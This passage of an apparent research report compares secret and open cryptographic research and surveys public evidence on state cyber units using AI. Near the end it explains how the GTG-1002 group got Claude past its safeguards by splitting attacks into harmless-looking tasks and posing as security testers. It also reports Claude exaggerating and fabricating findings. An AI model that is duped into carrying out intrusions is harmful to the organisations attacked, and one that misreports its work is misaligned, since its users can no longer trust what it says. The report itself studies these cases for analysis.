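Telling the maker about a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix either. PHP's security team had known about one flaw for about two years but didn't make fixing it the top priority until the reports in August prompted it to. An agency that discloses a flaw may also need to show how an attacker could use it, which would reveal some of the agency's own skill.

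The American rules apply to individual flaws and do not require an agency to disclose the methods or models it uses to find them. An agency could therefore report every flaw it found and still keep secret its means of finding more.

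## How far secret state research has run ahead of open research

An agency can benefit from a secret method until someone outside discovers it. In cryptography, unlike most fields, it is sometimes possible to measure how long that takes, because agencies have released a few old papers, one of a cipher's designers has explained what his team agreed to hide, and researchers have reconstructed a secret method from malware. When both the secret discovery and the open one have dates, the lead is the time between them.

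### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key, and the British armed forces struggled to manage all their keys. James Ellis, who worked at CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, thought like everyone else that a shared key was unavoidable. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a telephone line on which the listener adds noise and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper cannot make out the speech even though the callers never shared a key.

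In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work in a similar way. The recipient picks a secret number, uses an enormous public table to turn it into a second number, and sends the second number openly. The sender scrambles the message using that number and another public table. The recipient unscrambles it using the secret number and a third table. An eavesdropper who has all three tables still can't read the message unless they can work back from the second number to the secret one. The proof showed only that the idea was possible, because the tables would have been far too big to build.

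Clifford Cocks replaced the tables with arithmetic in November 1973. In his version, the secret is a pair of large primes and the public number is their product. This is essentially RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described at MIT in April 1977.

Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They start from a known number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*^*a*, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*^*b*. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with *x*^(*ab*). All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number, which makes it hard to reverse. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976.

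Williamson did not write up this method until August 1976. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but gives no date. It came after a clumsier scheme that he described in January 1974, so his lead was between three months and just under three years.

Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) reports that GCHQ published Ellis's history in December 1997, a few days after he died. Diffie accepts the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, though an agency that claims credit 20 years late invites suspicion. GCHQ has since released two of Ellis's original papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

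GCHQ's mathematicians did not think of everything first. Ellis admits that they had not anticipated the knapsack scheme, a public-key method that Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented in 1977 and that turned out to be weak. He also does not claim digital signatures for GCHQ, though he deliberately left out specific applications. The U.S. Department of Defense credits that idea to Diffie and Hellman.

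### The cipher DES and differential cryptanalysis

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher relies on eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. The designers would not explain how they chose the entries, so many people suspected a hidden weakness.

The designers were in fact hiding DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key in a way that cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages, so the attacker can follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. If some differences come out more often than others, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

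Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of the team's rules was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs that share a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the rules secret because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries.

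Outsiders found differential cryptanalysis between 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a different cipher, and 1990, when Sean Murphy published the method. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a PC. Breaking the real cipher this way, with its 16 rounds, would require about 160 trillion chosen messages.

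This lead of 14 to 16 years is the longest well-documented one, and IBM held it as well as the NSA. According to a 1977 report from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), the designers said they had derived their criteria independently, but that some matched classified criteria. The NSA therefore probably knew the technique by then, and may have known it for much longer. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) gives the agency more of the credit, quoting NSA official Dickie George as saying that the agency had to change the S-boxes to make them strong enough. IBM's silence is the closest precedent for the AI companies' silence before the December 2026 encryption warning.

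### The hash function SHA-0

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and computers often sign the fingerprint instead of the message. If an attacker finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

The NSA designed a hash function, now called SHA-0, which NIST issued as a standard in 1993. In July 1994, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* announced a correction for a technical flaw without explaining it. NIST said the NSA researchers who had developed the function had found the flaw. The corrected version, SHA-1, differs only in one extra step that shifts some bits by one place.

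Four years later, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, by Chabaud and Joux, described an attack that needs about 2^61 steps, some 500,000 times fewer than the 2^80 of a brute-force search. The attack gave no advantage against SHA-1, which Chabaud and Joux took as strong evidence that the correction had worked. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had independently found a similar attack in 1997. If the NSA's unpublished attack was about as good as these, its lead was three or four years. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French defence centre, so French government staff published something similar to what the NSA had kept secret.

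Finding an actual collision took longer. *Collisions of SHA-0 and reduced SHA-1*, by Biham, Chen and colleagues, describes a SHA-0 collision that took about 2^51 steps to find. By 2004, NIST had acknowledged that researchers had broken SHA-0.

### Flame's forged signature

In May 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. Its makers had prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint under MD5, an old hash function. Microsoft signed the harmless one, and the makers copied the signature to the other.

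Cryptographers already knew this was possible. Wang and her colleagues had published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and his colleagues then developed a more powerful attack, in which the forger starts with two different documents and adds calculated blocks of data until their fingerprints match. They released software for it in 2009.

Stevens reports in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that Flame's collision attack matched no published method. He had expected to find his own attack. He had only one of the two certificates, but a collision attack leaves traces in each, and his program found them in 0.03 seconds. The certificate's validity began in February 2010, so somebody had probably been using a private variant for about two years. Stevens and Cramer (2012) said in *CWI cryptanalyst discovers new cryptographic attack variant in Flame spy malware*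 that designing the variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

Flame's collision attack looked less impressive on closer study. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that each collision took about 40,000 hours on one processor core and required roughly 27 times as many MD5 calculations as the public attack. They saw expertise but no sign of superior techniques. Stevens had noted that Flame's version suited massively parallel computers, which may have offset some of the extra computation.

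Flame's makers may have been hiding a better attack, though Fillinger and Stevens point out that using the free software would have been an easier way to do that. The makers' advantage came from finding a part of Microsoft's systems that still signed with MD5, and from having the computers to keep trying until a forgery worked. Most experts believe a state was responsible, and the Washington Post cited unnamed officials who said Flame was a joint American and Israeli effort.

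| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in the open | Lead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years | Papers that GCHQ released |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Papers that GCHQ released |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to just under 3 years | Papers that GCHQ released, and Ellis's memory |
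| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1988–1990 | At least 14 to 16 years | A designer's account and a 1977 report |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | By July 1994 | 1997–1998 | 3 to 4 years | Official notice of a flaw |
| Flame's MD5 attack | By about February 2010 | A cheaper attack was public by 2009 | None shown | Reconstruction from the malware |

### Is the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead?

The former cryptographer who discussed Turchin's argument put the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead, and others have repeated similar figures, but none of the leads in the table is that long.

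The popular figure for secret research's lead may come from confusing that lead with the time a secret takes to come out. GCHQ revealed Ellis's proof almost 28 years after he wrote it, and Coppersmith explained the design of DES after 20 years. Both delays fit the figure, but open researchers had made the same discoveries long before these disclosures.

SHA-0 is better evidence against a broad lead. If the NSA had been 20 years ahead in 1993, it would have known what outsiders knew in 2013. Yet it released SHA-0 with a flaw that outsiders found within five years, and in 2005 Wang and two colleagues announced an attack on its replacement, SHA-1. If the NSA had weakened SHA-0 on purpose, it would have had no reason to correct it publicly a year later.

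People who worked at the agency have made smaller claims. Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, told a conference in 2010 that the agency was ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). Snow also said the agency read what outsiders published, whereas the former cryptographer thought its mathematicians mostly ignored academic work.

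Shamir, who was on the same panel, doubted that the NSA had been ahead at all in public-key cryptography. He had searched hundreds of titles from the agency's declassified technical journals and found no research on the subject. Snow replied that people who invent the same thing in parallel may use different words for it. That is a fair point, since GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption". Shamir's search was also limited because only some of the articles were public.

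The NSA's lead in cryptography was probably shrinking by 1989. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, describes an NSA paper from that year that stages a debate about sharing cryptographic technology with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing fast. The side against sharing relies less on the agency's better mathematics than on the gap between what outsiders know in theory and what they use in practice.

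Blaze suspects that the NSA has a large advantage in areas that few civilians study, such as decoding unknown radio signals. Diffie said at the 2010 panel that real eavesdropping raises many problems that outsiders cannot legally work on. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, Schneier suspected that the agency might also have unknown techniques against elliptic-curve cryptography, partly because the NSA was encouraging its use. He thought longer keys would probably be a sufficient defence.

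### The secrets that never came out

These cases are not a fair sample, because the longest leads are the most likely to be missing. Ellis writes that agencies normally reveal such work only once they are sure that secrecy has no further benefit. If the NSA found a technique in 1985 that still works and that nobody outside has discovered, it would not be in the table.

Cases where an agency was behind are missing too, because when outsiders make a discovery first, the agency can read their paper and say nothing. Ellis's remark about the knapsack scheme is a rare admission. Leaving out these cases makes agencies look more advanced than they were, while leaving out their long leads has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the agencies knows which effect is larger.

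So the record doesn't rule out a 30-year lead in one technique, but a lead that long across all of cryptography is much less plausible, because it would make the NSA's public mistakes with SHA-0 and SHA-1 hard to explain.

### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

Turchin used the NSA's record in cryptography to argue that an agency could get ahead in AI. But the conditions that produced the longest leads in cryptography were unusual. The work needed little equipment. Ellis thought of his central question in bed and proved the answer in minutes. There was also little competition. When Hellman began, colleagues told him he was wasting his time because the NSA had worked on such problems for decades and would classify anything new he found.

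The open research community was substantial by the 1990s, and the table's only lead from that decade is three or four years. By 2010, Flame's makers were using a method that seems to have been worse than a freely available one. These are very few cases from which to draw a trend, but they fit the debate in the 1989 paper.

Frontier AI is much more like cryptography in 2010 than in 1970. Thousands of skilled people work on it outside government, and training needs expensive hardware, so secret state research is unlikely to gain the kind of lead in general-purpose models that it had in cryptography when DES was designed.

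Some parts of AI still resemble older cryptography. A small group could discover a better training method, which may fit on a page, and tell nobody. An agency could also lead for years on a task that outsiders have neither the data nor the legal right to study, such as picking out useful signals from intercepted military traffic. But a lead over published research would mean less than it did in cryptography, because AI companies also have unpublished methods.

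### HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system meant to resist quantum computers. NIST had been considering HAWK as a standard. Its designers included people at Stevens's institute, CWI, and at Leiden University, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

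HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would reduce this to a problem in about half as many dimensions. They knew of no way to apply their result to HAWK, but Claude found a symmetry that worked.

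For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The two full-strength versions remain impractical to break, but the estimated work to break them also fell, from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182. The designers could have compensated by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement.

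HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices to find and check the attack. Several copies of the model worked together, and when one rejected the crucial idea too early, another found a way to make it work. The researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. Eight weeks earlier, Schneier (2026) had written in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that AI "isn't advancing cryptography".

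The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied known tools more thoroughly. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. That shortage helped discoveries stay secret. If a model can do much of the search for attacks for $100,000, neither an agency nor a company can count on keeping a discovery secret for 16 years.

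Agencies may keep an advantage in checking results. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. Anthropic also used Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but that attack is still far too slow to run. Claude found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was right. Snow said that the NSA had people with doctorates "doing nothing but cryptography", so it could probably check such results faster than most companies.

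The HAWK result shows what a company could discover and publish in July 2026, but not whether the NSA already knew of it. The agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April and could have run the same search, or its own mathematicians might have found the symmetry earlier. If it did know, it could have warned NIST, as it did about SHA-0, or waited to see whether foreign governments would adopt HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no attacks in which anyone could have found traces of the method, as Stevens did with Flame. Anthropic gave the US government an advance copy of its findings, but neither has said publicly whether the NSA already knew of them.

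## What is known about state cyber units and their use of AI

GCHQ took almost 28 years to reveal Ellis's proof. Public knowledge of what cyber units are doing with AI today comes from officials' testimony, military tenders, leaked files and investigations of hackers who got caught. These sources show a fair amount about how the units are organised, what they want and which tools some of them use. They rarely show how well the tools work, because the best evidence would be intrusions that the victims have not noticed.

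### Official statements and budgets

Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force carries out its operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), the force reached full strength in 2018 with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, and in 2022 it received permission for up to 14 more teams. Some teams watch and block foreign hackers who threaten the United States, some support military commanders abroad, some protect military networks, and others supply analysis and planning. In June 2026 a commission organised by two Washington research institutes called this structure insufficient and proposed a separate service with about 20,000 people in uniform.

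General Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, did not tell senators in April how many staff he had, but he said they had deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, to search allies' networks for intruders. More than two dozen of these deployments took place in 2025, and the malicious software they find is often published afterwards. He gave much less detail about attacks. He praised staff who helped "integrate cyber effects" into the American operation in Venezuela, but did not describe those effects.

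Rudd was equally brief about AI. He listed detection, exploitation and command among its uses, and said that many of the command's pilot projects were "having operational impacts today", without giving an example. He was speaking to legislators who help set his budget, so he had much more reason to mention successes than failures.

A week earlier, he had told House members that Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. He did not elaborate on the figures, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). A mission could be anything from a routine check of a friendly network to the sabotage of an air defence system, so the total does not show how often the command attacks anyone or how often it succeeds.

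For fiscal year 2026, US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations", out of a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. For 2027 it asked for $138 million. According to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), the command wants to use AI to develop targets and plan missions faster, to analyse malicious software, and to give its staff language models on networks at several levels of classification. In 2024 it set up an AI task force in one elite unit, which it plans to copy across the whole organisation.

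Even the larger sum is only about 3% of the $4.1 billion requested for Cyber Command in the 2027 defence budget. The planned spending falls again, to $50 million in 2029. The command may expect to pay for AI out of its ordinary budgets by then, or the later figures may be placeholders.

Breaking Defense describes the $5 million as Cyber Command's first dedicated spending on AI. It is the first in the command's own budget, but the Pentagon had been paying for AI there for years through another office.

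### Project IKE

That earlier AI was Project IKE, which began in 2012 as Plan X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to replace the whiteboards and handwritten notes military hackers used to plan operations. According to a 2020 report by the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, IKE tracked the work of about 200 people in the operations centre that Cyber Command and the NSA share. It could run a series of hacking programs automatically, and it estimated a planned attack's chance of success as a percentage. Its developers also wanted it to give commanders a number for the risk of damage to civilian networks.

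DARPA worked on Plan X fairly openly. In September 2018 the programme's manager demonstrated the system to a reporter at a conference, using invented data. Three months later, the Strategic Capabilities Office, a more secretive part of the Pentagon, took over the programme and renamed it. After that, the published budget gave only its name and cost. The Pentagon was spending $27 million on it in 2020 and planned to spend $30.6 million in 2021. Each sum is more than five times the $5 million that later counted as Cyber Command's first AI funding.

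IKE is a clear case of AI research becoming classified, but the people who described its abilities had reasons to admire it. One ran the division of the contracting firm that built much of it. Another, the retired general Ed Cardon, had spent years urging the government to use cyberweapons more. Several sources told the Center for Public Integrity that IKE would soon be able to do many of its tasks without human help. The Pentagon could easily have checked IKE's forecasts by seeing whether about 70% of the attacks it gave a 70% chance of success actually worked, but nobody has published such a check.

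By 2026, Cyber Command's AI work was scattered. In September Ronzelle Green, a former head of research at the agency that analyses satellite images, replaced Novotny as its chief AI officer. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) quotes an official as saying that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", and reports others as saying that Green should bring the projects together. This lack of coordination makes it less likely that Cyber Command has one large, well-organised secret AI programme. It is weaker evidence about the NSA, which has had its own AI Security Center since 2023.

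### What other governments say about themselves and their rivals

China publishes much less about its cyber units than the United States does. In April 2024 it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had been responsible for military hacking as well as space and electronic warfare, and turned its cyber branch into a separate Cyberspace Force. The defence ministry said the new force would defend the country's network borders and counter intrusions. It did not mention offensive operations or give figures for staff or budget.

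Where information is missing, foreign officials have offered their own claims. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a congressional budget hearing in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. He may have been right, but he was requesting funding and did not explain whom he was counting.

Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, testified in April 2026 that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in their operations. Her written statement, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), relied on industry analysis, including a Google report on hackers who used its Gemini model at every stage of their work. Her testimony and Google's report are therefore not independent sources for the claim, although she may also have had secret evidence that she could not cite in public.

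Britain's National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together, published a paper on its methods in 2023. In it, the force acknowledged that it carries out operations daily and explained that it often tries to make opponents lose trust in their own information and technology. It did not describe any operation in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether it had worked.

### How much the official record left out in 2013

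In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the Washington Post a classified budget for the American intelligence agencies. The budget showed that the agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013). Most were against Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. Kelly's *Disclosed* quotes the Post as writing that the Obama administration treated all such operations as clandestine and declined to acknowledge them.

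The budget also described GENIE, a $652 million project to break into foreign networks and leave hidden software, called implants, on computers and routers. Public documents had not revealed the project before the leak. According to NDTV (2013), the NSA had a little over 21,200 implants in 2008 and expected to control at least 85,000 by the end of 2013.

The same documents showed that the NSA had access to more machines than its staff could handle. The Post reported that GENIE had 1,870 staff in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines that held active implants. The NSA was therefore building an automated system, called TURBINE, to manage potentially millions of implants. Language models that could read a stolen document and decide what to look for next came years later, and they might now help solve this problem.

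A government that kept GENIE secret could do the same with a substantial AI programme, so the $138 million request is best read as a minimum for what the United States spends on AI for hacking. But the leak mostly revealed how much hacking the agencies did, and is not evidence that their AI was far ahead of everyone else's.

The available counts of cyber operations measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend. Cardon told the Center for Public Integrity that the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive cyber operations, while the secret budget listed 231 in a single year. Both figures may be true, because Cardon was talking about military attacks that needed high-level approval and the budget covered the intelligence agencies. Rudd's figure of 8,000 missions is a third kind of count.

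### Procurement papers

In 2026 Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the American cyber force, asked companies for ECHOTRIBBLE, a tool made of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. According to the public part of this correspondence, reviewed in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents would move through networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing" targets, and would have to work "with minimal human oversight", including on networks with no connection to the internet.

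In an example on slides from a June event for contractors, the software arrives on a laptop, finds the other devices on the same network, and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. Companies submitted 65 short proposals. Five companies presented their ideas in October, and the Army picked one, which it has not named.

The public papers left some doubt about whether the tool was for attack or defence, since a defender might also want to remove a threat from a network. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) resolved this by reporting on a leaked document in which the Army answered contractors' questions and described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The Army also explained in the document that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting something from it.

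ECHOTRIBBLE is good evidence of what the Army wants, but no evidence that the Army has it. The slides gave a prototype date of about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. The Army only chose a bid on 8 October and still had to write a contract, so the prototype was almost certainly going to be late. The six-month schedule suggests that the winner will build on an existing AI model, since it would be hard to train a competitive new one in that time. If so, the programme fits the view that the military gets its strongest AI from companies, although the NSA could have a similar tool that it has not shared with the Army.

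The Army's defensive agents are further along. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians, to build agents for particular jobs in network defence. By October the task force had planned a whole protection team made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The agents practise in a sealed test environment before they work on the Army's real network, and people check their work and retrain them before they move on to the next task.

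Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent could yet take risks on its own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. In October he said that none of the agents had strayed from its instructions. He did not say how many intruders they had caught or how many false alarms they had raised, which would be better measures of how well they work.

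The Army received more than 100 proposals for a related defensive project called Griffin. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an IT company, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). An Army colonel said that the private sector drives innovation in AI and cyber operations.

Eubank's caution is consistent with the "minimal human oversight" of ECHOTRIBBLE, because he was describing agents that already exist and the tender describes one that the Army would like to have. The tender shows that the Army wants autonomous hacking software, but not that it is close to releasing any. In 2026, the commander of an Army brigade that carries out cyber operations wrote in the brigade's magazine, The BYTE, that the government was already deploying AI in "even offensive cyber". This complicates the picture slightly, but the commander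 gave no details, and the claim would be true if a soldier used a chatbot to help write an exploit.

Tenders are one of the best sources on China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, found 343 AI-related contracts, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. In a later study, the centre found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, many of them to private companies and universities rather than the large state-owned arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek.

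These records suggest that the Chinese military, like the American one, buys much of its AI from outside. But the researchers could read only unclassified notices, and contracts for the most sensitive hacking tools are the most likely to be missing. Purchasing officers also have reason to call ordinary software "intelligent" when their superiors demand more AI, so a count of contracts may overstate the amount of AI while leaving out the most important projects.

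### Leaked files

In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor based in Shanghai, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, product brochures, lists of victims and years of employees' chats. i-Soon broke into foreign governments and telephone companies for China's police, intelligence service and military. It charged about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. In the chats, employees complained about low pay and worried about losing customers to competitors.

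A year later, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors said the company had worked for at least 43 offices of the police and the Ministry of State Security, and had charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They said it sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. The prosecutors may have drawn partly on the leak, but they also had the FBI's investigation, so the charges make it more likely that the files are genuine.

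The i-Soon files revealed that struggling businesses competing on price did at least part of China's hacking, which many outsiders had pictured as the work of disciplined military units. The files are a poor guide to China's best abilities, since the state is unlikely to give its most valuable tools to a struggling contractor that could not keep its own chats secret. Companies also tend to exaggerate in brochures for customers, and nearly all of the material predates the spread of capable language models.

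More recent leaks have the same limits. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to be using AI to run convincing fake personas online. It had also collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied it. GoLaxy's work was closer to propaganda than to hacking. In November 2025 a Chinese security blog reported a leak of more than 12,000 files from Knownsec, a large security company in Beijing. The files reportedly included hacking tools and lists of foreign targets. Most outsiders saw only samples, so claims about the full collection deserve caution.

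The best-known Russian leak is the Vulkan files. A source angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave journalists thousands of pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor, and a group of newspapers published their findings in March 2023. The company had designed a system called Scan-V, which would search the internet for vulnerable computers and store the results for later attacks. Another system, Crystal-2V, would train people to attack railways, airports and power supplies. The documents date from 2016 to 2021. Western intelligence agencies thought they were authentic, but the journalists could not establish whether Russia had used these systems in real attacks.

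People with access also leak information by talking to reporters. In March 2025 Daily NK, a news site in Seoul, reported that North Korea was setting up Research Center 227 under its Reconnaissance General Bureau, with about 90 specialists who would develop hacking techniques, including some that used AI. The report relied on an anonymous source inside the country, and no outsider has been able to visit the centre or examine anything it has made. North Korea very likely has a project of this kind, since its hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to figures that Sutton cited, but the thefts do not confirm the report.

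A report about Israel's Unit 8200, also from March 2025, has more support. The Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit had been building a language model similar to ChatGPT, trained on huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages, and a former intelligence officer who said he had led the work had already talked about it at a conference in Tel Aviv. The unit wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects, which commercial models handled badly.

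This is the clearest public example of an agency training its own language model on secret data. The model probably gave the unit a capability that nobody could buy, but it was built to understand intercepted conversations, and the reports don't suggest that it could write exploits or that it beat the best company models at anything else. The unit also depended on outsiders. Reservists who worked for American technology companies reportedly helped build the model. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it had been providing to an Israeli military unit, after reports that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers.

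Leaks usually show things their subject wanted to hide, so they are less likely than official statements to be propaganda. But leakers choose what to copy and may add or remove files. Leaks also come from places with weak security or unhappy staff, so if an agency keeps its best AI within a small, well-paid and loyal team, that team is the part of the agency least likely to appear in a leak.

### Forensic reports and indictments

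When a company discovers an intruder, specialists try to work out who was responsible from the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the attackers' active hours. This is how the public knows about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that hid inside American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for a conflict. Prosecutors can add evidence from seized servers and secret surveillance. In July 2018, US prosecutors named 12 Russian military intelligence officers and gave the numbers of the two units they worked in.

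Both kinds of source cover only hackers who got caught. Indictments also reflect diplomacy, because a government decides when to accuse a rival and how much evidence to reveal. The accused rarely come to court, so defence lawyers seldom test that evidence. Most large security companies that publish in English are in the United States or allied countries, so the public knows far more about Chinese and Russian intrusions than about American ones. China has begun to make similar public accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three named people of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the NSA.

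AI companies now produce a new kind of forensic report, which can draw on the instructions that attackers typed into a model and the answers it gave. A victim sees only what the attackers did on its own network.

The most detailed example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a commercial programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

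The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The hackers chose the targets and had to approve the main steps: the first exploit, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

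Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure depends heavily on what counts as work. In one of the company's examples, Claude spent one to four hours on an attack and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing it, so the human share of the time would be about 1% to 14%. The estimate covers only the attacks, not the time people spent building the system that ran them.

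Unusually, the report includes evidence of how badly the tool worked. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything. They relied mostly on free, widely available hacking programs.

Several security specialists were sceptical. Anthropic had not published technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let others look for the group in their own records. Nor had it named the victims or explained how it linked the group to the Chinese state. Some specialists doubted that hackers could get so much out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people to get open-weight models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also corrected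 its statement that the attack had reached thousands of requests per second, as the real rate was a few per second.

The criticism is strongest on attribution, which outsiders still cannot verify. The claim that a model could carry out most of an attack looks much more plausible than it did in 2025, because newer models have completed entire attacks on simulated networks with the British AI Security Institute observing. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model seem powerful, but if that had been its motive, it would have been odd to publish so much about the model's mistakes.

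The company's next large report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some had links to China, Russia, Iran or Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. CyberScoop describes one case as an espionage campaign by Russia-aligned hackers against more than 20 organisations, and another as an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Governments also used Claude to write intelligence reports and search surveillance databases. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making this surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments watched.

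### Why state hackers' use of public models reveals little about the best tools

These cases might suggest that China and Russia have nothing better than Claude, but they don't prove it. If the two countries had something better, their hackers would seem to have little reason to use an American product whose maker can watch them and close their accounts.

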